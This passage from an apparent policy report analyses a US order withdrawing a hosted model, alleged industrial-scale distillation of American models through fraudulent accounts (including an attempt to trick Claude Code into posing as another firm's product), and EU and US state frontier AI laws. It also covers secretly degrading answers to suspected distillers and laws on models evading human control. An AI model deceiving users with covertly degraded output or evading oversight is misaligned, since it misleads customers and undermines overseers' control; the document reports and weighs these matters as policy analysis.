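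The main legal difficulty is that users of a hosted model never receive the model. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But the law requires a "release" of the technology, and someone who uses Fable 5 sees only its replies. Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely was not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

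Commerce could reply that access gives away part of the technology because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with a comparison to ordinary software. With a lot of work, a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's human-readable source code from the version that a computer runs. Yet the regulations don't treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see, then, why the possibility of distillation should make access to a chatbot an export.

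This is a strong objection, though a court might give more weight to national security or to how much faster AI can copy AI. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce lifted the order a week later, so the customer no longer needed a court to restore access to the model.

### From controlling weights to controlling access

The government had earlier tried to control the weights themselves. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, Commerce issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which restricted exports of advanced chips and extended export controls to model weights. In May 2025 the Trump administration said the rule would have "stifled American innovation", announced that it would rescind it, and stopped enforcing it. The administration also promised a replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What’s Next for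 the AI Diffusion Rule*. Commerce had no published category for weights to rely on when it wrote to Anthropic a year later.

The January rule had a firmer legal basis than the June order in one respect, because weights are the technology itself and sending them abroad plainly transfers it. That transfer is also the step that nobody can reverse. But the rule could not have dealt with the problem in Amazon's report, which concerned misuse of a hosted model whose weights had not moved. It would also have done little to prevent theft, because thieves would ignore the licence requirement.

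Export controls are even harder to apply to open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that they can work only if governments apply them at the right points. An order like the one of 12 June would have achieved almost nothing against a model whose weights were already public. If Fable 5's weights had been published, many thousands of people could have downloaded them in the three days between its release and its withdrawal.

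### A voluntary scheme that resembles licensing

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a voluntary arrangement for new frontier models. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) reports that a group led by the National Security Agency was to design a framework under which developers give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before release. Executive Order 14409 explicitly created no mandatory licence, and Just Security explains in a separate analysis that it could not lawfully have created one without authority from Congress.

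The scheme soon looked less voluntary. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, though it had planned an open launch. In July two people told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organisations could use the latest models, a choice the companies had previously made. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) also includes a White House official's denial that the government approves releases.

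*The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published by Lawfare in October, calls the result a de facto licensing system, as Conner had two months earlier in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. No single step amounts to a licence, but officials now set the standards a model must meet, choose who gets early access and influence when it is released to the public. Companies deciding whether to refuse a request also know what happened to Anthropic. The framework was reportedly finished in early August, but officials have not published it, so outsiders cannot tell which models it covers or whether it limits what developers may share with foreign governments.

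Some who do not oppose the administration also make this criticism. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, which generally favours lighter regulation, describes the scheme as involuntary pre-approval. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* objects that the June order rested on no agreed test or threshold. Some commentators suspected a political motive, because the Pentagon had been in dispute with Anthropic since February and had labelled it a supply chain risk. The government has not shown that the dispute played no part, and its secrecy makes the suspicion hard to dispel.

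"Licensing" fairly describes the practical effect, with some qualifications. OpenAI agreed to the limits on GPT-5.6 and got permission for a broad launch within two weeks. The arrangement also differs greatly from the licences proposed in 2023, which would have rested on published standards and covered training as well as release. Officials can now see a model shortly before the public does, but the voluntary scheme does not require a developer to protect its weights or monitor its internal tests. Conner accepts that the government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model, and wants Congress to create a temporary power to do so, with disclosure and review by the courts. Anthropic also supports a power to block unsafe releases, provided a law sets out a clear and fair process.

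### What a withdrawal cannot undo

Users of a withdrawn model keep the answers they already have. If someone had used Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June to find a flaw in a bank's software, that person would still have known about the flaw and had any working attack on 13 June. The Discord group kept whatever Mythos Preview had written for it. Anthropic stores Fable 5 conversations for 30 days, which can help it identify misuse and warn a victim.

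A withdrawal, however fast, also has no effect on weights that have already left the developer's systems. If an intruder at a cloud host had copied Mythos 5 before 12 June, the order would have ended the defenders' access without stopping the intruder from running the stolen copy.

The interruption caused harm that restoring the models did not undo. Defenders who relied on Mythos 5 went without it for at least two weeks, while any attackers with comparable tools could keep using them. Businesses that had built products on Fable 5 learned that they could lose access to it in an evening, which gives them a reason to choose open-weight models, which nobody can switch off. If many of them do, governments will have less control over the models in use.

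Some of the benefits also remain after a model is withdrawn. Mozilla's 271 repairs to Firefox would have stayed in place even if Anthropic had shut down Mythos Preview the next day.

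## The distillation campaigns against American models

Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but its customers kept every answer the model had already written. With enough of a model's answers, another developer can train its own model to give similar ones. This method, called distillation, lets a model's abilities spread even while its weights stay on the owner's servers. In September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale.

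### How one model learns from another

The imitator writes many questions or tasks, collects the strong model's answers, and fine-tunes its own model to produce the same text. The software reduces −log *p* for each token, as in ordinary training, but the text comes from the strong model, called the "teacher". The answers contain worked solutions and usable code that the imitator would otherwise have to buy from human experts or discover by trial and error.

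*What "Distillation" Actually Does for Chinese AI Companies* (2026) points out that the word had a narrower meaning when researchers introduced it in 2015. In that sense, a "student" model learns from all the probabilities a "teacher" model calculates. If the teacher gives token *i* a probability *q*ᵢ and the student gives it *p*ᵢ, training reduces −Σ *q*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. The student learns how likely the teacher was to choose each token, as well as which one it chose. Customers of a hosted chatbot normally see only the chosen tokens, so they learn less from each answer. Companies that distil their own models have all the probabilities, and Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026) describes the technique as a common part of post-training.

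Stanford researchers made Alpaca for less than $600. They had an OpenAI model write 52,000 instructions and answers, then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on them. Unlike the original LLaMA, Alpaca usually did what users asked.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. More careful tests showed that the models had picked up ChatGPT's confident style but not its knowledge, and had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training examples did not cover.

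Reasoning models are better to distil from because they write out the steps as well as the answer. When DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, it also fine-tuned several smaller open models on R1's output. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives their scores on two mathematics tests, AIME and MATH, and a difficult science test, GPQA.

| Model | Active weights | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
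| DeepSeek R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student still does well on the easier mathematics test, but on the science test it scores only a little above the 25% expected from guessing. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same breadth of ability. It also warns that distilled models may do better on well-known tests than in general use.

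### What the American agencies allege

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) on 8 September. In it, they accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, through millions of requests that broke the American companies' terms of use. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate technique, but they consider it the "critical core" of how these six companies develop models.

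They say DeepSeek wanted help with reasoning, legal work and writing, and Moonshot with software engineering and mathematics. They also say Alibaba used Claude and GPT-5 to improve its models' programming and customer service. MiniMax, they say, also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to write its own internal software, and tried to trick the tool into responding as if it were a MiniMax product. Pogorelec (2026), in *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, adds that Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to develop its models' reasoning.

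SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the agencies' evidence, which includes groups of accounts with similar registration and payment details, and up to millions of queries on a single topic. MiniMax redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. Outsiders can't check most of this, because the account records belong to the American companies. SecureWorld notes that the agencies infer that the Chinese government knew about the campaigns, and present no direct evidence that it organised them.

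The NSA, CISA and FBI write that DeepSeek distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but some of the dates do not fit. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 the following month, when most of the 12 did not yet exist. The agencies may mean later updates that DeepSeek released under the same names. In that case, most of the list is irrelevant to V3's $5.6 million training cost, which the agencies call misleading because it leaves out the value of distilled data. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run, and the agencies offer no estimate of their own.

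They also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 was available for three days in June and again from 1 July, and Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. Moonshot therefore had less than three weeks to use Fable 5's data, enough to influence the last rounds of post-training but not the months of work before them. Their list of models that Moonshot distilled also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which anyone may download.

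### What the laboratories detected

American companies had been making similar accusations for months. According to the Jamestown Foundation, OpenAI did so on 12 February and Anthropic on 23 February. Just Security reports that Google also found attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. It adds that, as early as 2024, Microsoft's researchers had seen people allegedly linked to DeepSeek taking large amounts of data from OpenAI's service.

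Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It said it had identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, technical details of the requests and, in some cases, other firms' observations. It traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign before the company had released the model it was training, and could compare the requests with MiniMax's public plans.

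In June, Anthropic told American senators about a larger campaign by people it linked to Alibaba. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports 28.8 million exchanges and more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. By September, Anthropic was attributing to Alibaba more than 151 million exchanges between May and July, peaking at nearly 3 million a day, according to Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). The two periods overlap, so adding the totals could count some exchanges twice.

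Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, or about 7,700 per exchange. It also reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek R1 into another model. The table applies the MiniMax rate to the other companies, which allows only a rough comparison because exchanges vary greatly in length.

| Company | Exchanges reported by Anthropic | Approximate tokens | Compared with 4 billion |
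|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion | 0.3 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 26 billion | 7 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion | 25 times |
| Alibaba (May to July 2026) | 151 million | 1.2 trillion | 290 times |

On these figures, Alibaba, MiniMax and perhaps Moonshot collected enough to make a substantial difference to a model. The case against DeepSeek depends much more on what it took from other companies, or on requests that Anthropic did not detect. Anthropic believes that DeepSeek used some requests to have Claude grade other answers, and others to have it write politically safe replies to questions about dissidents. Training on those replies would teach a model to avoid subjects censored in China, without making it more capable.

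### Replies from China

PC Gamer reported that the Chinese embassy called a similar White House accusation in April "pure slander". Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's September figures. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports no answer from any of the six companies to the agencies' accusation.

DeepSeek partly answered the charge in 2025, in material published with its *Nature* paper on R1. The company said it had not deliberately included OpenAI's output in V3's pre-training data, but that the web pages it collected contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This is plausible, since such text is now common online, but it does not address Anthropic's later claims about accounts.

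A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai argues that Washington has used the issue of distillation to unite Congress, government agencies and companies behind a common policy. The American companies benefit from the accusations. Anthropic, for example, supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and argues that they are more effective than China's progress suggests because much of that progress depends on American models. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to want an independent check of its records, though it doesn't make them false.

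### How much distillation explains

The six companies also employ talented researchers, train on their own chips and borrow published ideas. In April, Epoch AI tried to separate these causes. It found that Anthropic had spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, combined. It then asked what could help companies with so little compute keep up.

Chinese companies probably do not have enough of an advantage in talent to close the gap with the leading American companies. DeepSeek has invented several important ways of saving compute, but the leading American companies can afford more experiments and pay junior researchers about twice as much. Copying published ideas helps Chinese companies, but American companies can copy Chinese ideas in return. Distillation is more one-sided, because the weaker company gains more from the stronger one's answers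 than the stronger company gains from the weaker one's.

Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation makes a company's compute go several times as far. If it tripled the value of MiniMax's compute, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to about 3.3-fold. The evidence is thin, and Epoch AI calls its own conclusion weak. Olmo 3, an open model trained with distillation among other methods, needed only a sixth as many tokens as comparable models. OpenAI's "mini" models seem to be several times smaller than the models they learned from, yet people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The first saving is in tokens and the second is in model size.

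Some researchers who use the technique think its effect is limited. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) writes that developers mostly use distilled answers to give a model a starting point, and that the large gains then come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Beren, who works at Zyphra, a company that also distils, thinks Chinese laboratories do it mainly because it is much cheaper than hiring experts, and that they could pay Chinese experts to write similar material if they lost access.

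Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes about open models, doubts that Chinese companies use the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning. He argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that this would cost too much and that using a model to grade answers gives messy results. Anthropic's report that DeepSeek used Claude as a grader shows that a company tried this, but not that it worked well.

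The agencies' description of distillation as the "critical core" looks too strong. Epoch AI found that MiniMax and Zhipu used far more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which would be strange if they were mainly copying. Moonshot also had to train Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights. Kimi K3 beat Fable 5 on 12 of the 35 tests that Moonshot chose to publish, and GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). A model distilled from several others can beat one of them, but this many wins suggests that Moonshot also contributed a good deal itself.

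The White House takes a more moderate position than the agencies on how capable distilled models are. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, wrote in the April memorandum that distilled models lack the full abilities of the originals but can be sold for less.

The best test would be to train the same model twice, once with answers from American models and once without. Only the accused companies could do this, and they have no reason to publish the result. If American companies cut off access, outsiders could watch whether the next Chinese models fell further behind, although a chip shortage at the same time would make the cause harder to identify. Testing the models on new, private questions would also help, since a shallow imitation should do worse on them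 than on familiar ones.

Another approach is to look at abilities that Chinese companies could not copy because American developers withheld them. If Chinese models acquired such an ability as quickly as other abilities, distillation could not be the cause. Hacking is a partial example, since Anthropic and OpenAI keep their models' strongest hacking abilities for trusted users. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the best open-weight models six to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, compared with about four months overall. One would expect this larger gap if distillation mattered, but Chinese companies may also have put less effort into hacking.

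### What the defences cost honest users

Identity checks make it harder to open accounts under false names. Anthropic has tightened them for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had most often exploited the special access it gives those groups. The checks therefore fall on people who often have little money or few identity documents. They also require a company to hold more personal data, which someone could steal.

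**Usage limits** restrict how much each account can collect. At the peak of the campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba, more than 3,500 accounts made nearly 3 million exchanges a day, or about 860 each. To cut the total by 90%, Anthropic would have had to limit every account to about 86 exchanges a day. Many ordinary users would never notice, but a programmer running an AI agent could reach the limit in a morning.

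Detecting coordinated accounts affects fewer people if it works well. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. But eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) cautions that heavy honest use can look similar. Suppose a company has a million accounts, 3,500 of them belong to distillers, and its detector catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag about 3,300 distillers' accounts and 10,000 honest ones. Even if it wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest accounts, they would make up nearly a quarter of those flagged.

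The agencies also want American companies to compare their records, since each sees only part of a campaign. This could catch more distillers and reduce mistakes. But competitors would be exchanging information about their customers, and SecureWorld notes that nobody has settled who would organise this or what legal protection the companies would have.

**Altering answers** is the most controversial recommendation. The company would give suspected distillers subtly less useful replies, for example with shallower reasoning, without telling them. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers* that the agencies intend this for cases in which the company is highly confident in its suspicion. An honest customer wrongly suspected of distillation would pay for worse answers without knowing it. SecureWorld reports that the agencies would have companies inform safety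 researchers and outside evaluators of such changes. Otherwise a researcher might publish test results that don't reflect the answers ordinary customers get.

**Hiding a model's reasoning** withholds the text most useful for training a student model, though the finished answers are still useful for training. It also prevents customers from checking how the model reached an answer, which matters when a doctor or engineer needs to find a mistake. Outside researchers lose a way of noticing when a model plans something it shouldn't.

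A company can avoid the problem by keeping its best model for internal use or for a few customers, but then everyone else goes without it. OpenAI has said that defences should not interfere with permitted use, according to the America First Policy Institute's *China’s Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*. No available defence fully avoids such interference, but one can still be worth having if it makes distillation slower and more expensive, because models go out of date quickly.

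None of these measures controls what the student model can do once it exists. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. The imitator can add its own safeguards, but it can also omit from the training data every example in which the teacher refused a dangerous request.

### Theft, breach of contract or ordinary learning

Distillation is easiest to challenge as a breach of contract. The leading American companies forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China. But if a developer gets the answers through someone else, the American company may have a claim only against the person who opened the account. It would also have to enforce any judgment against a Chinese company in China.

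Copyright offers less help, because a model's answers, like its weights, may not count as human expression. Claiming copyright would also put the companies in an awkward position because, as Johnson (2026) notes in *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, they face lawsuits from authors, artists and news organisations for training on copyrighted work without permission. They can reply that they object to the false accounts and broken terms, not to learning from somebody else's text.

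Under American trade-secret law, a competitor may buy a product and study it to work out how it was made, but may not obtain a secret by misrepresentation. A company that opened thousands of accounts under false identities could therefore be liable, even though studying a model's answers is lawful in itself. The American developer would still have to identify the secret, which is difficult if its model gives the same answers to any paying customer. It would have a stronger case for the model's hidden reasoning than for ordinary replies.

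"Theft" is a loose description, because the owner keeps its model and loses part of its lead. A court might find fraud or breach of contract without finding that anyone stole property. Congress could create a clearer offence. Just Security describes a bill, DAAMTA, that would have the government publish recommended defences and set up a voluntary, confidential way for companies to report distillation campaigns.

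In bayesiansapien's (2026) summary, Lambert argues that the phrase "distillation attacks" confuses a standard training method with using false identities and breaking safeguards. He worries that new rules might force Western academics and small laboratories that build on Chinese models to stop, while Chinese companies would probably continue anyway.

It would be difficult to separate legal distillation from unauthorised distillation. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines used answers from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its own model, Inkling, and had a legal way to do so. If Moonshot had trained Kimi K2.5 on Claude's answers, Inkling may have gained some of Claude's abilities even though Thinking Machines never opened a false account.

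## What the laws of Europe and the American states require at each stage

Contract and trade-secret law mostly help a developer after somebody has copied its model. The European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 are newer laws that instead put duties on the developer. They apply to both development and release, as Anderljung and colleagues recommended in 2023, but none of them requires a regulator's approval before a company trains or releases a model.

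### Where the rules come from

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced capabilities. Article 55 requires developers of these models to test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure adequately secure.

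The Act gives little detail about these duties, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to draft a code of practice. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes one way to comply. Companies may choose another, and following the code does not conclusively prove that a company has obeyed the Act. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggested that the code's chapter on safety and security might also influence what people expect of AI companies outside Europe. Meta refused to sign the code, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, but must still obey the Act.

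Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls it the first law of its kind in the United States. New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill that June. It would have banned the release of any model that its developer found to pose an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", as MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate* explains. New York's governor signed the bill in December but negotiated an amendment, which became law on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended act has no such ban and copies much of California's wording. Illinois followed in July 2026, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says all three state laws use the same template.

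The state laws deal with "catastrophic risk", which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The definition covers the "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model, so a risk can qualify before anyone outside the company has used the model.

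### The duties at each stage

The table shows the main duties of the largest developers. Its last row describes SB 1047, a stricter Californian bill that never became law.

| Law, start date and maximum fine | Before and during training | Internal use | Release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act and code.** Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026: 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Notify the Commission; test at set points; secure the weights | Continue only if the risk is acceptable; secure the weights | Full risk assessment, usually with outside testers; report to the EU's AI Office | Monitor use; report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days; update the risk report |
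| **California SB 53.** January 2026. $1 million per violation | Publish and follow a safety framework that covers weight security | Send the state risk summaries, by default every three months | Publish a summary of the risk assessments | Report critical incidents within 15 days |
| **New York RAISE Act.** January 2027. $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | As in California; also file a disclosure statement | As in California, on a schedule the regulator accepts | As in California | Report critical incidents within 72 hours |
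| **Illinois SB 315.** January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028. $1 million, then $3 million | File a disclosure statement; from 2028, publish and follow a framework | As in New York | As in California | Report critical incidents within 72 hours; annual outside audit from 2028 |
| **California SB 1047.** Vetoed in 2024. 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% | Secure the model; write a safety protocol; be able to shut the model down | Assess the risk of critical harm first | No release if the risk is unreasonable | Report safety incidents within 72 hours; annual outside audit |

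A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the Act's compute threshold, or of learning that it will. This duty can arise before training starts. Under the code, the company then has four weeks to finish the framework that explains how it will manage the risks.

In New York and Illinois, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current disclosure statement. This is a form of registration, though it resembles the development licence proposed in 2023. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires the company to file its names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and gives the regulator no power to refuse because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

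The state laws address internal use more than older product laws did. A developer must explain in its framework how it reviews risks before using a model "extensively internally", and how it manages the danger that a model will get round human oversight. The regular summaries also give officials information that they would otherwise have only if the company volunteered it, as Kwon and Casper pointed out. However, the summaries are confidential, and California lets the developer choose a different reasonable schedule.

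The EU's AI Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market, so it is less clear how far the Act covers internal use of a model that its developer never intends to sell, such as the research model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in. If a model is intended for the market, the code applies throughout its development. Signatories test the model at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training, and continue developing or using it only if they judge the risk acceptable.

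At release, the code requires much more than the state laws do. Outside evaluators normally have to test the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, and under the code, 20 working days is appropriate for most tests. The evaluators should be as good at bringing out the model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it. In the three states, a company only has to publish summaries of its own assessments and say how far outsiders were involved. It could apparently release a very dangerous model without breaking these laws, as long as its framework allowed this and the company described the risk truthfully.

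### SB 1047 and copies outside the developer's control

SB 1047 passed California's legislature in August 2024. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million. The bill required the developer, before training began, to protect the model against sophisticated attackers, write a safety protocol and be able to carry out a "full shutdown".

A full shutdown meant stopping the training and every copy of the model that the developer controlled. The bill did not require a developer to switch off other people's copies, which would have been impossible. If this shutdown duty had applied to Meta in 2023, it could have complied by turning off its own servers while thousands of people kept running the leaked LLaMA.

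Other parts of the bill did cover copies outside the developer's control. Developers had to take reasonable care to prevent a model and its "derivatives" from causing or enabling critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage or something comparably grave. Derivatives included copies that other people had modified. Someone who used at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, costing more than $10 million, to fine-tune a model became responsible for the result; otherwise the original developer remained responsible. A company that published weights would therefore have had to consider beforehand what others might do with them, as OpenAI later did when it retrained gpt-oss to be dangerous.

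Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, after technology companies lobbied hard against it. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost and ignored whether anyone used them in risky settings. He warned that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. It differs mainly in leaving out the earlier bill's shutdown requirement, ban on unreasonably risky releases and duty to secure a model before training. SB 53 mostly requires companies to publish their plans and carry them out, which makes it much easier to comply with but lets developers set their own standard of safety.

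### Why the laws count compute

All four laws rely mainly on training compute to decide which models they cover, since a developer can estimate it before the model exists. SB 53 applies to anyone who has used "or intends to use" enough compute. California's Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions every year and must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will cover them.

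The AI Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much. In California's law, this total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). New York and Illinois use the same wording.

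A series of updates can therefore take a model over the threshold, because the compute for each update is added to that of the original training. Suppose a company trains a model with 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes three updates of 1.2 × 10²⁵ each. The total is 9.4 × 10²⁵ after the second update and 1.06 × 10²⁶ after the third, so the model becomes a frontier model only with the third update. The AI Act also counts fine-tuning before release, and a recital to the Act adds the compute used to generate artificial training data. The state laws do not mention such data, an omission that matters more as developers use models to write training material for their successors.

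Several of the best-known open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b, fall below both thresholds. Kimi K3 has 104 billion active weights. By the 6*ND* estimate, a model of that size would pass the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3 used, but would need about 160 trillion to pass the American one. The leading open-weight models of 2026 may therefore fall under the EU's strictest rules but outside the state laws.

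The states also use a revenue test. Most duties in the table apply only to a "large frontier developer", meaning one that has trained a frontier model and, with its affiliates, earned more than $500 million in the previous year. A smaller frontier developer must still report critical incidents, publish basic facts about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

### Capable models below the American threshold

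On 4 December 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed most of the recent gains in ability to better methods and said outsiders had usually overestimated how much compute Anthropic used.

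If Kaplan counted compute as the state laws do, most of the Claude models of 2026 are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained at least one model above the threshold, but its framework would only have to cover models above it. The duties to publish risk assessments and report critical incidents would not apply to the others. Anthropic publishes long reports on its models anyway, but another company in the same position could legally publish nothing. Some of the models might still be covered if a model's total has to include compute used on earlier versions, and Kaplan's statement does not settle this.

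The revenue test does not fill the gap. A company has to meet both conditions, so the test can only narrow the law's coverage. A rich company that fails the other condition is still not covered, and neither is a small company with one very capable model.

Officials can only recommend changes to the definitions. California's Department of Technology must give the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. New York's regulator may suggest amendments in its annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's from 2029. Meanwhile, better training methods will probably bring more capable models below the threshold, as Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023.

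The AI Act handles this better. Its lower threshold covers any Claude model trained with between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP, and the Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ because of its abilities or number of users. But the Act may cover too much. In a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting wrote that they had expected the rules to apply to about 5 to 15 companies. They warned that hundreds of models might pass the threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to consider raising it, to make it easy for companies to contest the presumption and to look at thresholds based on abilities.

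Kaplan's figures are a reason not to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶, because that would exclude some of the models the rules are meant for. They also partly support Newsom's objection to SB 1047, although he was worried about small specialised models and Kaplan's figures are for general-purpose ones. A legislature could keep compute as the first test but apply the duties to all of a company's most capable models once any of them exceeds the threshold. The company would still know in advance that the law covered it, and could not avoid the rules by training its next model more efficiently.

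### Publishing a security policy and reaching a security level

The state laws require a large developer to publish a security policy and follow it, but they do not set a minimum level of protection. The policy must describe the company's "cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights" against insiders and outsiders. New York requires a detailed description. None of the three laws mentions RAND's security levels or specifies which attackers a company must be able to stop.

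A company that promised SL2 and achieved it would therefore comply, while one that promised SL4 but achieved only SL3 could be fined, even though its weights would be safer. This gives companies a reason to promise little. A company can also weaken its promises later if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, and it can redact details that would endanger its security if published.

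Publishing a policy still has some value, because California's attorney general can now sue a company that breaks a security commitment in its SB 53 framework. Before 2026, a company that broke its own commitments risked mainly embarrassment. Arguments that a company is breaking its commitments, such as the one that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own at its cloud hosts, could now become legal questions.

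The AI Act describes the level of protection it requires only as "adequate". The code more specifically requires each signatory to choose a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to resist. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, who together correspond roughly to RAND's SL3. A company has to consider state hackers only if it expects them to attack. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy apparently based on an earlier draft of the code, explicitly requires at least SL3, whereas the final code mentions RAND's report only as an example of guidance that a company might compare itself with.

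The code also lists security measures. The company keeps a register of every device that stores the weights, which helps address RAND's concern about forgotten copies. It sets up alerts for copying to unapproved devices, encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only in temporary memory. It limits how many staff can access the weights, checks their backgrounds, and regularly hires people to attack its systems. A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same aim.

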